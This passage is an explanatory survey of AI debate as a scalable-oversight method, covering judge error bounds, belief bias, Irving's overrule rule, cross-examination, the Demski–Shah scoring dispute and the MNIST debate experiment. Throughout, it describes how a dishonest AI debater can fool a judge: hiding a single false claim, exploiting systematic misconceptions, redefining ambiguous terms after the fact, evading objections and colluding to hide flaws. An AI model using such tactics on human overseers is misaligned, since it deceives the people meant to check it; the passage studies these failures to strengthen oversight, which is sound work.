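However, an honest Alice's minimum reward does follow from the new definition. If Bob's estimate is off by *e* at one level and by at most *f* at the next, she earns at least *e* − ρ*f* at the first level, before weighting. Errors at the next level count ρ times as much, so the *f* she earns there is worth ρ*f* and cancels the loss. This cancellation repeats at each level down to the judge's check, leaving her with at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

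Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the revision, identified two other weaknesses in an October 2026 paper. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice may still do well with a false answer to a particular one. Bob's best strategy also depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways, which makes training harder. In Li and colleagues' own protocol, where Bob picks among the sub-claims at random, one strategy works for him on every question, whatever Alice does, but he may have to repeat the debate many times to catch her.

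Their protocol works for the same class of arguments. They prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only collect human judgements and can't inspect how people reach them. If a tree splits each claim into ten at each of three levels, and all the claims must be true, ρᵈ is 1,000. To be right at least 90% of the time, Bob and the judge together would need at least 800 human judgements, even if they could see the whole tree. Bob might be able to predict most of these. In doubly-efficient debate, he would go through all 1,000 steps and leave one for the judge, but a tree with ten such levels would have ten billion steps.

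Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might exploit limits on what Alice can compute. When the judge is a computer program, theorists can also design stronger protocols by using the program's code. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because it would require something like reading the code behind a person's decisions.

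## When is a judge confident in a false final statement?

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he can't find the false claim. He can also lose after finding the false claim and leading the debate to it, if the judge believes the claim.

The debate about primes ended on Alice's claim that 91 is prime. The number is odd, doesn't end in 5 and isn't in the multiplication tables most people memorise, so a judge could easily think it is prime. Alice would then win with a false total of 26, even though Bob had played perfectly and every addition was correct.

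### One mistake in fifty numbers

Suppose the judge classifies every number up to 100 correctly except 91, which it calls prime. This judge is right 98% of the time on a number picked at random from 51 to 100. But Alice can choose any of the 40 non-primes in that range as her extra prime, and if she chooses 91, the judge rules for her every time. Bob can't win by disputing a different count, because every count that leaves out 91 is true.

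An honest Alice, by contrast, can lose by giving the correct total of 25. Bob can lead the debate to 91, where she has to say that it isn't prime, and the judge will side with him. The only total she can defend against a good opponent is 26, because the judge thinks 26 of the numbers are prime.

Let *e*(*x*) be the judge's chance of misjudging a claim *x*. An accuracy test measures the average of *e*(*x*) over the claims in the test, which is 1/50 here. If Alice lies, her chance of winning can be as high as the largest *e*(*x*) among the false claims she can make the debate end on, which is 1 here. Debate therefore needs a limit on the judge's largest error, which a low average doesn't provide.

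Random errors do much less damage. A judge who misreads a random 2% of claims is also right 98% of the time, but Alice then wins only 2% of the debates in which she lies, wherever she hides the extra prime, and training penalizes the lie in the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on this difference in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. AISI expects random errors to average out over training and worries only about systematic errors, which repeatedly favour the same false claims.

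Alice doesn't have to know about the judge's mistake in advance. If she tries hiding places at random during training, she picks 91 about once in 40 attempts. Training makes this choice more common because it is the only one that earns a reward. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same effect in research done by AI agents, where optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

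Irving and colleagues saw such a concentration in their experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only a few pixels and chose between the two digits the debaters had named. With random pixels, its mistakes fell on many different digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, the judge was right more often, but the lies that still worked were mostly about 8s and 9s. A liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. This was probably because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest debater could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have a line.

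### When one weak spot is enough

Alice can convince the judge of a false answer with a single false claim, if the judge accepts that claim and her whole answer can rest on it. Ideal Debate allows this because every claim in an explanation has to be true. Alice can surround the false claim with true ones, as she did when she assigned sample 7 to the original paint layer, so that Bob has nothing else to attack.

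Alice's false claim is harder to defend if her argument must tolerate errors. In the example from Li and colleagues, at least 17 of the 66 papers she cites don't support the claim. If the judge misjudges one of those 17, a Bob who picks a paper at random still has a 16 in 66 chance of catching her, instead of 17 in 66. She would be safe only if the judge got all 17 wrong. One misjudged paper could be enough only if she claimed a bare majority, and an argument that sensitive to error loses under their rules.

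However, all 17 mistakes may have the same cause. A judge who doesn't know that a certain statistical test is unsuitable for small samples will accept every paper that misuses it. Li and colleagues call their guarantee worst-case because it holds for every question, but they treat the judge's answers as correct by definition, so their protocol doesn't protect against mistakes like these.

### A claim the judge already believes

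People often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion instead of whether the conclusion follows, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues ask whether Bob can win at all if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's may depend on a premise that both debaters know is true but the judge rejects.

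Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of claims that work this way. A judge might think that supersonic passenger aircraft have never existed. Alice says that an accident in 2000 happened on a test flight and showed that such aircraft weren't feasible. Bob can correctly reply that it was a commercial flight, but a test flight sounds more likely to someone who has never heard of supersonic airliners. Bob first has to establish that airlines flew them, and the judge may resist that too.

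Looking up the claim may not correct the mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 106 people answer 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. A quarter of GPT-4's answers were wrong. Participants' confidence in those answers still rose after their research, though by less than for correct answers. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4.

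That experiment had no opponent whose job was to find the contradiction. In a debate, Bob could direct the judge to the page that refutes Alice. This is his best reply to a judge who would otherwise look only for confirmation, but it works only if the judge trusts the page more than the original belief.

Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies. The simplest is a majority vote among randomly chosen judges. Suppose each of five judges independently has a 30% chance of accepting a particular false claim. The majority will accept it only about 16% of the time. But if most people think 91 is prime, and each judge has a 70% chance of accepting that claim, the majority will accept it about 84% of the time, and adding more judges raises that chance further. Voting therefore makes things worse for popular misconceptions, which are the claims a liar would choose.

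Another remedy is to give more weight to better judges. Irving and colleagues cite research in which tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how prone people were to belief bias. They also suggest identifying good judges by how often they agree with the majority, but when most judges share a misconception, this method would give more weight to those who hold it.

Training, practice and the wording of the instructions might also help. In one cited study, people scored higher on science tests when instructed to focus on what is known rather than what they believed. The evidence on working conditions is less clear because results conflict on whether time pressure affects belief bias.

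The remaining suggestion is to find out which questions people can't judge reliably. If the rules then keep debates away from those questions, a lying Alice can't choose one to exploit. The AISI outline similarly proposes letting debaters block types of claim that humans tend to get wrong. But an honest Alice couldn't use those claims either, and some true answers may depend on them. These rules also don't help with misconceptions that nobody has noticed yet.

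Well-trained debaters would probably learn to influence the judge's bias. Irving and colleagues think this would help if reducing the bias is easier than strengthening it, and hurt otherwise.

### Words the judge does not know

Sometimes the judge has no prior opinion because the words in the final statement mean nothing to them. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. In slightly simplified form, it has four statements:

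1. The free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. It has only one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor.

Both debaters accept the first three statements, and Alice says the fourth is false. The judge can settle this without knowing what any of the terms mean. If a treasurer is the bookkeeper of a club, there is only one club, and it has only one bookkeeper, then there is only one treasurer. The statements about functors have the same structure, so anyone who accepts the first three must accept the fourth, and Alice loses.

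The judge has checked only the inference. If there were two clubs, the reasoning about the treasurer would be just as valid, but its conclusion could be false. The judge relies on the debaters' agreement that the premises are true. That agreement is reasonable evidence as long as one of them would notice a false premise and gain by attacking it. But two copies of the same model may share a misconception, and then neither will object.

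Even in this example, a newcomer would miss that "only one" is ambiguous. Mathematicians say that a left adjoint is unique "up to isomorphism", which means that two people may construct different ones, but both will have the same structure. If "only one" means exactly one object, the third statement is false and Alice is right to reject the fourth, but if it means one structure, Bob is right. The judge, who knows neither meaning, would find the inference equally convincing in both cases.

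If Bob doubts a premise, his best move is to dispute it, so that Alice has to explain it in simpler terms. This works only if the judge won't accept a premise just because it sounds scholarly. Kenton and colleagues have such a rule against advanced results cited without proof, but they let the judge decide which results are advanced and which are standard, and nobody in the debate can use a search engine. A judge who mistakes an invented theorem for a standard one will still accept it.

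Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but contains a flaw the opponent doesn't point out. They would accept a judge who admits to not knowing, but write that "successful lies could be disastrous".

### A claim that looks well formed

A final statement can also use familiar symbols in a way that makes no sense. Harth did this by accident in his linear algebra proof, where he calls the vectors α*v* and αᵏ*v* greater than zero. He correctly wrote "not zero" in his original solution and made the mistake only when he split the proof into claims for a judge.

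Here α is a positive number and *v* is a list of seven numbers that aren't all zero. A judge who remembers that the product of two positive numbers is positive will probably approve the claim, especially since the previous claim is that α > 0. But a list such as (2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) is neither greater nor less than zero. The claim wouldn't follow even if *v* were an ordinary number, because *v* could be −3.

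The slip does no harm in Harth's proof, but a liar could use it to prove something false. With the 120-degree rotation on R⁶, the vectors *v*, *Tv* and *T*²*v* add up to zero although none of them is zero. Alice argues as follows:

1. *v* > 0, *Tv* > 0 and *T*²*v* > 0, because none of them is zero.
2. A sum of positive quantities is positive.
3. Therefore (*T*² + *T* + *I*)*v* > 0, so it is not zero.

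The conclusion is false, and the only mistake is the "greater than" sign in the first line. If Alice had written "not zero" throughout, the second line would have failed, since two nonzero quantities can add up to zero. The judge might have noticed that, but with "greater than" signs the argument looks like school algebra.

In Ideal Debate, Bob can only point to the first line, and the judge has to find the problem alone. If the rules let him add a sentence, he can ask whether (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) is greater than zero. The judge can see that the question has no sensible answer without knowing what an operator is. Similarly, Bob could win the debate about 91 by giving the counterexample 7 × 13 = 91, which the judge can check with a small calculation.

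Developers could also require debaters to state mathematical claims in a formal language such as Lean, which would reject the first line however natural it looked. In ordinary language, though, nothing prevents a debater from using a word where it doesn't apply.

### True facts chosen to mislead

In the three cases above, the judge accepts a false claim. Kovařík and Carey show that a judge can also go wrong when every statement is true. In their model, a set of features describes the world, and each statement truthfully reveals one feature. The judge knows how likely each combination of features is and updates correctly on what the debaters reveal. The judge errs only by treating the revealed features as if the debaters had not chosen them strategically.

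Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on. They are, but the judge thinks each switch has an independent 50% chance of being on. Each debater can make five statements. The honest debater reveals that five of the ten switches are on, and the liar talks about switches that have nothing to do with the question. The other five remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that all ten are on at (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, and ends the debate about 97% confident in the wrong answer.

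On average, the judge does well on this question, because "no" is the right answer for all but one of the 1,024 possible settings of the ten switches. Kovařík and Carey therefore measure a debate by its worst case unless they say otherwise.

The judge could have avoided the mistake by asking why the liar never mentioned a relevant switch that was off. Naming one would have won the debate immediately, so if the liar could see all the switches and didn't name one, the judge should conclude that all ten are on. The same inference makes a single path informative in the prime count, but Kovařík and Carey's judge doesn't make it.

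The format also matters, because the debaters in this model can only reveal features. If the honest debater could say "all ten switches are on", the liar would have to name one that is off, and the judge would need to check only that switch. Kovařík and Carey think high-level claims like this, which the other side can hold a debater to, are probably critical to debate's success.

In another of their examples, the judge is confident throughout but keeps changing sides. The question is whether an odd number of the ten switches are on. As before, all ten are on, so the true answer is no, but the judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being on. Every time a debater reveals another switch that is on, the judge assumes it is the last and reverses the verdict. If each debater makes three statements, the judge is between 91% and 96% sure after each one. Whoever speaks last wins, because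 that debater can either reveal one more switch to reverse the verdict or change the subject to leave it as it is.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by reversing the debaters' speaking order. If that changes the result a lot, the debate probably doesn't track the truth. The test wouldn't catch the first example, where the liar wins in either order. They also warn that their worst cases might become the norm if the judge starts with biased beliefs about the world.

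### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Replies such as 7 × 13 work on particular claims. Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 paper, looked for a general rule in a 2025 AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

Theorists design debates to reach the same result as a complete procedure that would take too much work to run, such as a large tree of questions with a human answering those at the bottom. The debate skips most of the procedure's steps. But if the human's answers are systematically wrong, the full procedure may give a bad result, and a perfect debate will reproduce it. Repeating a question helps against random errors, but the procedure has to ask different questions to get around a systematic one.

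Irving doesn't assume that anyone knows which questions people get wrong. He assumes only that they are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution. He then gives Bob a new power:

- Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks some questions as ones on which he will overrule the judge.
- If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
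- He may mark no more than a fraction ε of the questions.

If the assumption holds, Bob can mark every question that the judge gets wrong. In the prime count, suppose the possible questions are the numbers from 1 to 100 and ε is 1%. Bob marks 91, so when Alice claims 26 primes by counting 91 as prime, he overrules the judge and wins.

But Bob can abuse the same power. If Alice gives the true total of 25, Bob can mark 53 and declare that it isn't prime. Alice therefore can't defend any exact total, but she can still defend the claim that there are at least 20 primes, because Bob can remove only one of the 25. Irving's result is that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. Without such an argument, she loses even if her answer is true, much as an honest Alice gains little from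 an unstable argument in prover-estimator debate.

The outcome is less clear when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob can then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, so he may miss some of the judge's errors. Irving thinks something meaningful would still hold, but isn't confident.

### Which questions count?

The rule depends on where the fraction ε is measured. If it is measured on the questions that people normally receive, a low error rate is not enough for safety. A judge may be wrong on only 1% of those questions and still be wrong on almost every final statement, if trained debaters steer every debate into that 1%.

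The other possibility is to use the questions that trained debaters end on. Developers can collect these by running debates, but they still have to assume that the judge is usually right about them. The collection also goes out of date as further training changes what the debaters argue about.

A commenter raised a problem with measuring ε over a very broad range of questions. Suppose the judge could tell whether any computer program eventually stops, and a debate concerns one program. The programs relevant to that debate are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could mark every one of them and stay within his limit. Alice would lose unless she could prove her answer without the judge's help. The commenter assumed that Bob chooses what to mark after seeing the question, as he does in the version of the protocol that Irving describes.

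That version also deals with a practical difficulty. A list of every question that Bob would overrule would be far too long to write down. Irving proposes using a saved copy of Bob, which he calls Cliff:

1. Bob sees the question, and the system saves a copy of his state as Cliff.
2. To find out whether Bob has marked a question, the system asks Cliff and then restores him to the saved state. Cliff therefore can't change his policy from one question to the next.
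3. The system gives Cliff a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. With a limit of 1%, he should mark about 10 in 1,000 at most.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can overrule the judge wherever Cliff says so.

Both debaters can predict what Cliff will do, because they start from the same point. But Cliff has to work out at the beginning which of the judge's possible errors will matter, and Irving says this could be very hard. It might be easier to build up the set of marked questions as the debate moves down the tree. Irving doesn't know how to do that, because different branches can lead to the same question, and then it's unclear how to divide Bob's limit between those branches.

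### How low must the error rate be?

Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. The reply suggested that developers can sometimes compare the judge's answers with better ones from a team with more expertise and time. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This would show how many errors the system can guard against while remaining useful, but not how many errors people make.

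The AISI outline also leaves open how low systematic error must be. It suggests comparing human judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warns that the results may not carry over to fields without known answers. If a trained model imitates the human judge, developers have to limit both the human's error and the model's error in imitating the human.

As a rough illustration, suppose the judge has a 1% chance of answering wrongly on each final statement, and ρ, the measure of sensitivity from the previous section, is 3 at each of three levels. The chance that the conclusion is wrong can then be as high as 3 × 3 × 3 × 1%, or 27%. With ten levels, the limit is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Even these limits assume that Alice can't choose a final statement on which the judge is especially likely to be wrong.

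Later proposals try to improve the judge. *Can we trust the judge?* recommends including models of human cognitive biases in the debaters' adversarial training. It also builds on the idea of training Bob against a fixed Alice, so that he learns to find flaws a human would miss.

The same proposal uses signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people tell true claims from false ones and how readily they accept claims in general. Suppose one judge accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while another accepts 70% and 16%. In the standard model, both are equally good at telling the claims apart, but the first accepts claims more readily. A stricter threshold would correct that readiness without making either judge better at telling true claims from false ones. These rates are also averages, so they would not reveal a mistake like 91 unless researchers measured each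 kind of claim separately.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Diversity matters because a vote corrects a mistake only when most of the judges don't share it. When Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury, weighted voting improved the verdicts of human judges, but no kind of jury significantly helped language models.

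## Should the judge see only the last claim or the whole exchange?

A judge's chance of going wrong also depends on how much of the debate they consider. Under the 2018 rules, the judge sees every statement, and Kovařík and Carey also model a judge who uses the whole dialogue to decide which answer is stronger. In Ideal Debate, the judge rules on a single claim. A liar can use a long exchange to distract the judge, but a judge who sees only one claim may not understand it, or may never hear why it is wrong.

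### What a last claim borrows from earlier ones

Suppose the debate about the linear algebra exercise ends on the claim that (*T*² + *T* + *I*)*v* = α*v* for some positive number α. A judge who saw only this line wouldn't know what *T*, *I* and *v* stand for, and so couldn't check the claim, which is false for most choices of *T* and *v*.

Harth avoids the difficulty by treating a statement as a claim, including the meanings of all its terms, rather than as the words that express it. He also assumes that Alice uses each term in the same sense throughout. Real debaters have to write out their definitions, and a judge who reads those definitions has read part of the exchange.

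*Writeup* describes debate rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in late 2019. The judge receives a document containing every round but concentrates on the last one, and reads the earlier rounds only to find out what the final claims mean. Debaters can also number a passage and refer to it by that number later, and the judge can trust that the number always stands for the same text.

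A judge can read the whole exchange and still rule only on the end of it. Christiano explained in a comment on Demski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020) that if a debate about X turns into a disagreement about Y, the judge decides a shorter debate about Y and ignores the disagreement about X.

### Evasion in open debates

The OpenAI researchers had started with much looser rules. Two people took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers were supposed to judge the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, so the researchers switched to better judges who could question the debaters. But the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on one.

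In theory, the honest debater wins by leading the debate to the flaw in the other side's argument, but the dishonest debater often avoided discussing that flaw. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then added a new question for the honest debater to answer. Barnes and colleagues describe this as playing for time and trying to gain control of the discussion. Judges found it hard to track which objections each side had answered, and the debaters often repeated their most convincing points in slightly different words.

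A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that breakdown. If the breakdown was compelling, the honest debater spent the debate attacking it instead of presenting a better one.

The researchers therefore replaced free text with rounds:

1. Both debaters support their positions at the same time, each with two to four claims.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
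3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, or no challenged objection remains, the judge rules on the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Each argument is limited to 250 characters, including the claim it supports. Changing the subject no longer helps a debater much, because any objection they concede becomes part of their own argument. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

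### Words that change their meaning

The new rules exposed another problem. A debater with 250 characters can't define every term precisely, so a dishonest one can decide what a term meant after seeing which claim the other side disputes.

In an example based on one from Barnes and colleagues, Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She claims that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10, and that these add up to five. She doesn't say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

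| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in this range? | Do the two counts give the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 is in both ranges |
| Leaves out 5 | No, only 7 | Yes |

If Bob disputes the second count, Alice says she meant to include 5, and the judge finds two primes. If Bob disputes the addition, she says she meant to leave 5 out, and the judge sees that the ranges don't overlap. Either way, the judge rules correctly on the last claim and Alice wins with a false total. Reading the whole exchange wouldn't reveal the trick, because the debate follows only one path and Alice gives only one of the two answers.

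Bob can ask Alice what she means before he decides what to dispute. But in the physics debates, some terms had more possible meanings than anyone could clarify in the space available. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air bubble inside it. It could also mean the space the ice takes up under the water, or the amount of water its weight pushes aside.

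One dishonest argument was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" is ambiguous here. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but water would spill only if the total for ice and air increased, and it doesn't. Judges often missed the difference even when the honest debater pointed it out. They can't rule against everyone who makes an ambiguous claim, because honest debaters inevitably make them too.

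The researchers' solution is cross-examination, in which Bob questions a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate. In the example about prime numbers, the system copies Alice as soon as she has written her claims, and Bob asks the copy whether the range includes 5. The copy doesn't know which claim he will dispute, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says that 5 is left out, Bob disputes the count and shows the judge the copy's answer. If it says that 5 is included, he disputes the addition.

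Bob can ask about ten copies the same question and choose which answers to quote, so he can also show the judge any contradiction between them. The judge has little extra to read because the questioning takes place outside the main debate and each question and answer has at most 200 characters.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. Suppose Alice misstates the result of a long computation whose memory at each step is too large for the judge to read. She can describe the halfway state only vaguely, and each half of the computation may look right under a different reading of her description.

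With cross-examination, Bob can ask her copies about any single bit of any state. If their answers are consistent, he can treat them as a complete record and trace the error to a single step that involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the answers are inconsistent, he repeats a question until he has a contradiction to show the judge. But the proof requires Bob to know how the copies will answer and to find errors in an exponentially long record, so a real Bob could still lose to an obfuscated argument.

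Alice's copies might also avoid answering, for example by saying that Bob has framed the question badly. Barnes and colleagues argue that she then shouldn't be able to use the disputed claim herself, because Bob can quote her refusal. They are more worried about training, because each debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but needs all its own copies to give the same answer, and they think this game has no stable solution.

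Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers suggested substitutes to use in their experiments. In one, a teammate leaves the room and later answers the question using only what the debater had written up to that point. A commenter proposed that a debater should lose whenever the two answers differ, but noticed that two honest teammates could disagree if the question were obscure enough.

### What Bob can't say by pointing

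Cross-examination helps Bob only if he can quote the answer. In Ideal Debate he can only point, so he can't quote an answer, give a counterexample or warn the judge that Alice is being manipulative.

Demski gives a deliberately absurd example of a judge who needs such a warning. An AI system plans routes for a travelling salesman, and the judge approves any route the system calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its claimed length. Suppose Alice says her peaceful route is 40 kilometres long when it is 60. Bob can point to this claim, but the judge will still approve it. If Bob could also speak, he might only have to ask the judge to add up the distances. Demski assumes that people can correct such mistakes when someone explains them well enough.

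Harth strongly suspects that using Ideal Debate exactly as he defines it would be a disaster, because Alice could abandon the format and manipulate the judge directly. He would at least let the judge stop the debate early and declare a winner, and would probably let Bob say that Alice is being manipulative.

Harth describes a trade-off between open debate and strict rules. In an open debate, Bob can answer manipulation with as many words as Alice uses. Strict rules remove that protection but make it possible to prove when an honest Alice can win. Harth would stay as close to Ideal Debate as he could while dealing with the risk of manipulation.

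Letting Bob speak also gives a dishonest Bob more ways to mislead. He could accuse an honest Alice of manipulation, and the judge would have to decide whom to believe. A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* imagined someone with a popular understanding of quantum mechanics who has a week to prepare for a mathematical test on it. Two superintelligent systems offer help. One wants the person to do well and the other doesn't, but the person can't tell which is which. The commenter expected a poor result, because carefully chosen half-truths can easily disrupt a fragile understanding.

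The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* proposes, as a safeguard for open debates, that the judge not have to choose a winner. In these debates, the debaters and the judge talk freely, and the debaters can offer evidence that the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or a program to run. Even if debater A was clearer and answered every point, the verdict can stay at 50–50 if the judge still has no fully satisfactory reason to believe A's answer. An unsure judge in Ideal Debate, however, would have to rule against Alice.

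Christiano described a compromise that the OpenAI researchers had adopted by July 2020. After the shorter debate about Y, the debaters return to X and make new arguments. One of them may now see that they should concede. A debater who made an untenable claim about X is eventually penalized for it, on top of whatever they win or lose in the debate about Y.

### Can the judge trust a claim that nobody disputes?

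Whatever the judge reads, most of the claims that support an answer go unchecked. In the first prime debate, Bob disputed Alice's count for 51–100, so nobody examined her count for 1–50.

Barnes and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The judge can then accept anything both debaters agree on and should rule against a debater who has clearly lied. They consider this much easier than weighing two whole arguments against each other.

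Both debaters may be lying. The researchers reply that the instruction only has to make honesty the best strategy, and the verdict in a debate between two liars doesn't affect that. But they acknowledge that the verdict could matter during training. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater may get no reward for telling fewer lies than before.

Demski doesn't want judges to treat claims as honest at a stage of training when many aren't, so in his version of debate, the judge assesses each claim on its merits. This judge can check a proposed route, where one wrong distance exposes an error, but can't rely on the unexamined parts of an enormous tree. Demski therefore argues only that his version can handle problems like those in NP, not all of PSPACE.

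A commenter objected that if the judge can't trust the claims lower in the tree, a reasonable fraction of them must be false, and a few false claims can make the whole answer wrong. Most debates would then end in a wrong answer.

Demski replied that a claim can be honest in the sense that no single honest reply would refute it, or in the stronger sense that it would survive a whole debate. He thinks training can establish the first kind of honesty more easily, because debaters have to learn only one good reply at a time. Developers could then use these debaters to help the judge, and could train the next debaters to meet a higher standard.

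According to Christiano, how far a judge should trust an unchallenged claim depends on how many rounds of the debate are left. If there was time for ten more rounds and nobody challenged the claim, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it in a ten-round debate. If no time was left, the lack of a challenge is no evidence for the claim, and the judge should accept "X, because of Y and Z" only if Y, Z and the inference are all self-evident.

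He concedes that the assumption will be false early in training. Even at the end, the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. Demski also worried that debaters who know when the debate will end can save indefensible claims for the last round, and suggested ending it at a random point.

### When every rebuttal has a rebuttal

Demski wanted an argument for debate that doesn't require every right answer to have a tree of claims the judge can check. He assumes instead that every bad argument has a rebuttal that explains what is wrong with it. The same applies to bad rebuttals and to bad replies to them.

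In his game, the judge scores each turn as it comes, assuming that nobody will refute it later. A debater who seems to have refuted the previous statement gains one point and the other debater loses two, but there is no penalty for conceding.

In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second points out that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gains one point and the first loses two. The first then says that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. This also convinces the judge, and the second system concedes, so both finish with −1.

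The penalty is larger than the reward to discourage a losing debater from lying in the hope of having the last word. Suppose the second system's only remaining reply is a convincing lie. The debate has a 10% chance of ending before the first system can answer, and otherwise the first system is sure to refute the lie. If a refuted debater lost only one point, the lie would earn an average of 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points, more than conceding would. With a two-point penalty, it earns an average of 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8.

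Shah argued in his replies that this was unnecessary. If some honest arguments have no convincing rebuttal, and the debate is long enough to reach one, the honest debater also gets the last word under ordinary zero-sum scoring. But if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. In that case, either the second debater concedes immediately, or the two keep refuting each other and the last to speak wins.

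The larger penalty can even let a lie go unchallenged. Suppose the first system lies and the second has an honest rebuttal. If the second thinks the first is more than 50% likely to answer with another convincing lie, it does better by conceding. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". His essay also quotes Kovařík's related warning that debaters whose rewards aren't fully opposed may keep quiet about each other's flaws to protect their combined reward.

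Shah preferred rules like those of Barnes and colleagues because he thought they forced each side to answer the other's argument. Demski pointed out that the rules don't quite do that, so a dishonest debater could still try to move the debate to their own endless argument, as in his 2 + 2 example. Shah replied that the rules could require the debaters to examine both arguments in parallel, which would only double the work.

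By the end, Demski had added a note to his essay conceding that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring. Shah conceded that he had been wrong to argue that Demski's assumption about rebuttals shows that right answers have trees of checkable claims. They also agreed that debate might lead to honesty in practice if dishonest rebuttals are harder to find than honest ones, even if both always exist.

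They still differed over what to assume about the judge. Shah's argument works only if there are some honest claims that no lie can convincingly rebut. Demski wouldn't rely on that, because a sufficiently intelligent adversary might find a way to turn a human judge against any claim. He hoped that debaters who became good at honest argument during training would never discover how to lie well, since they would have to learn the whole skill of lying at once. But he acknowledged that it would be hard to become confident of this, and spelling out the argument had left him somewhat less convinced that debate would work.

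## What have experiments with real judges found?

Demski and Shah couldn't settle by argument how easily a clever lie would fool a human judge. Researchers have measured how often judges decide debates correctly, first using a small neural network as the judge and later using people and language models.

No judge in these experiments ruled on a final statement alone. Barnes and colleagues came closest when they told judges to concentrate on the last round, but those judges could still read the earlier ones. In the AI company Anthropic's 2023 debate project, by contrast, the judge evaluated the entire argument and didn't have to focus on a single crux. Anthropic expected this to make the process less brittle, but it also expected that some questions would take a huge amount of work to resolve and that others would perhaps be impossible.

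The experiments therefore can't measure how accurate a verdict on the last claim would be. They can show whether competing debaters point the judge to the decisive evidence and whether the judge then recognises it, and such a verdict depends on both.

### Judging a digit from six pixels

Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters were search programs that had access to the whole image, and the judge was a neural network that received only the few pixels they revealed. The researchers had trained the judge beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

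Each debater named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. The judge picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. It was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

The researchers played nine games on every image, one for each possible lie, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie worked. This made up for the judge choosing between only two digits in each game, which sounds much easier than choosing among ten.

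They also tried a version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit. The judge chose among all ten, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar:

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, lie not declared | Debate, lie declared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Suppose the image shows a 4. If the liar has said 9, the honest debater only needs pixels that distinguish a 4 from a 9. If the liar hasn't named a digit, the honest debater may use a pixel to rule out 9, and the liar can then choose pixels that make the digit look like a 7. With six pixels in total, the honest debater has three to rule out nine wrong digits. Irving and colleagues connect this to why short debates can work, because stating an argument in advance leaves fewer arguments to cover. Cross-examination has a similar purpose, since it commits Alice to one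 meaning of her words before she knows what Bob will attack.

The declared lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules didn't let the honest debater reveal an empty spot where the false digit would have a stroke.

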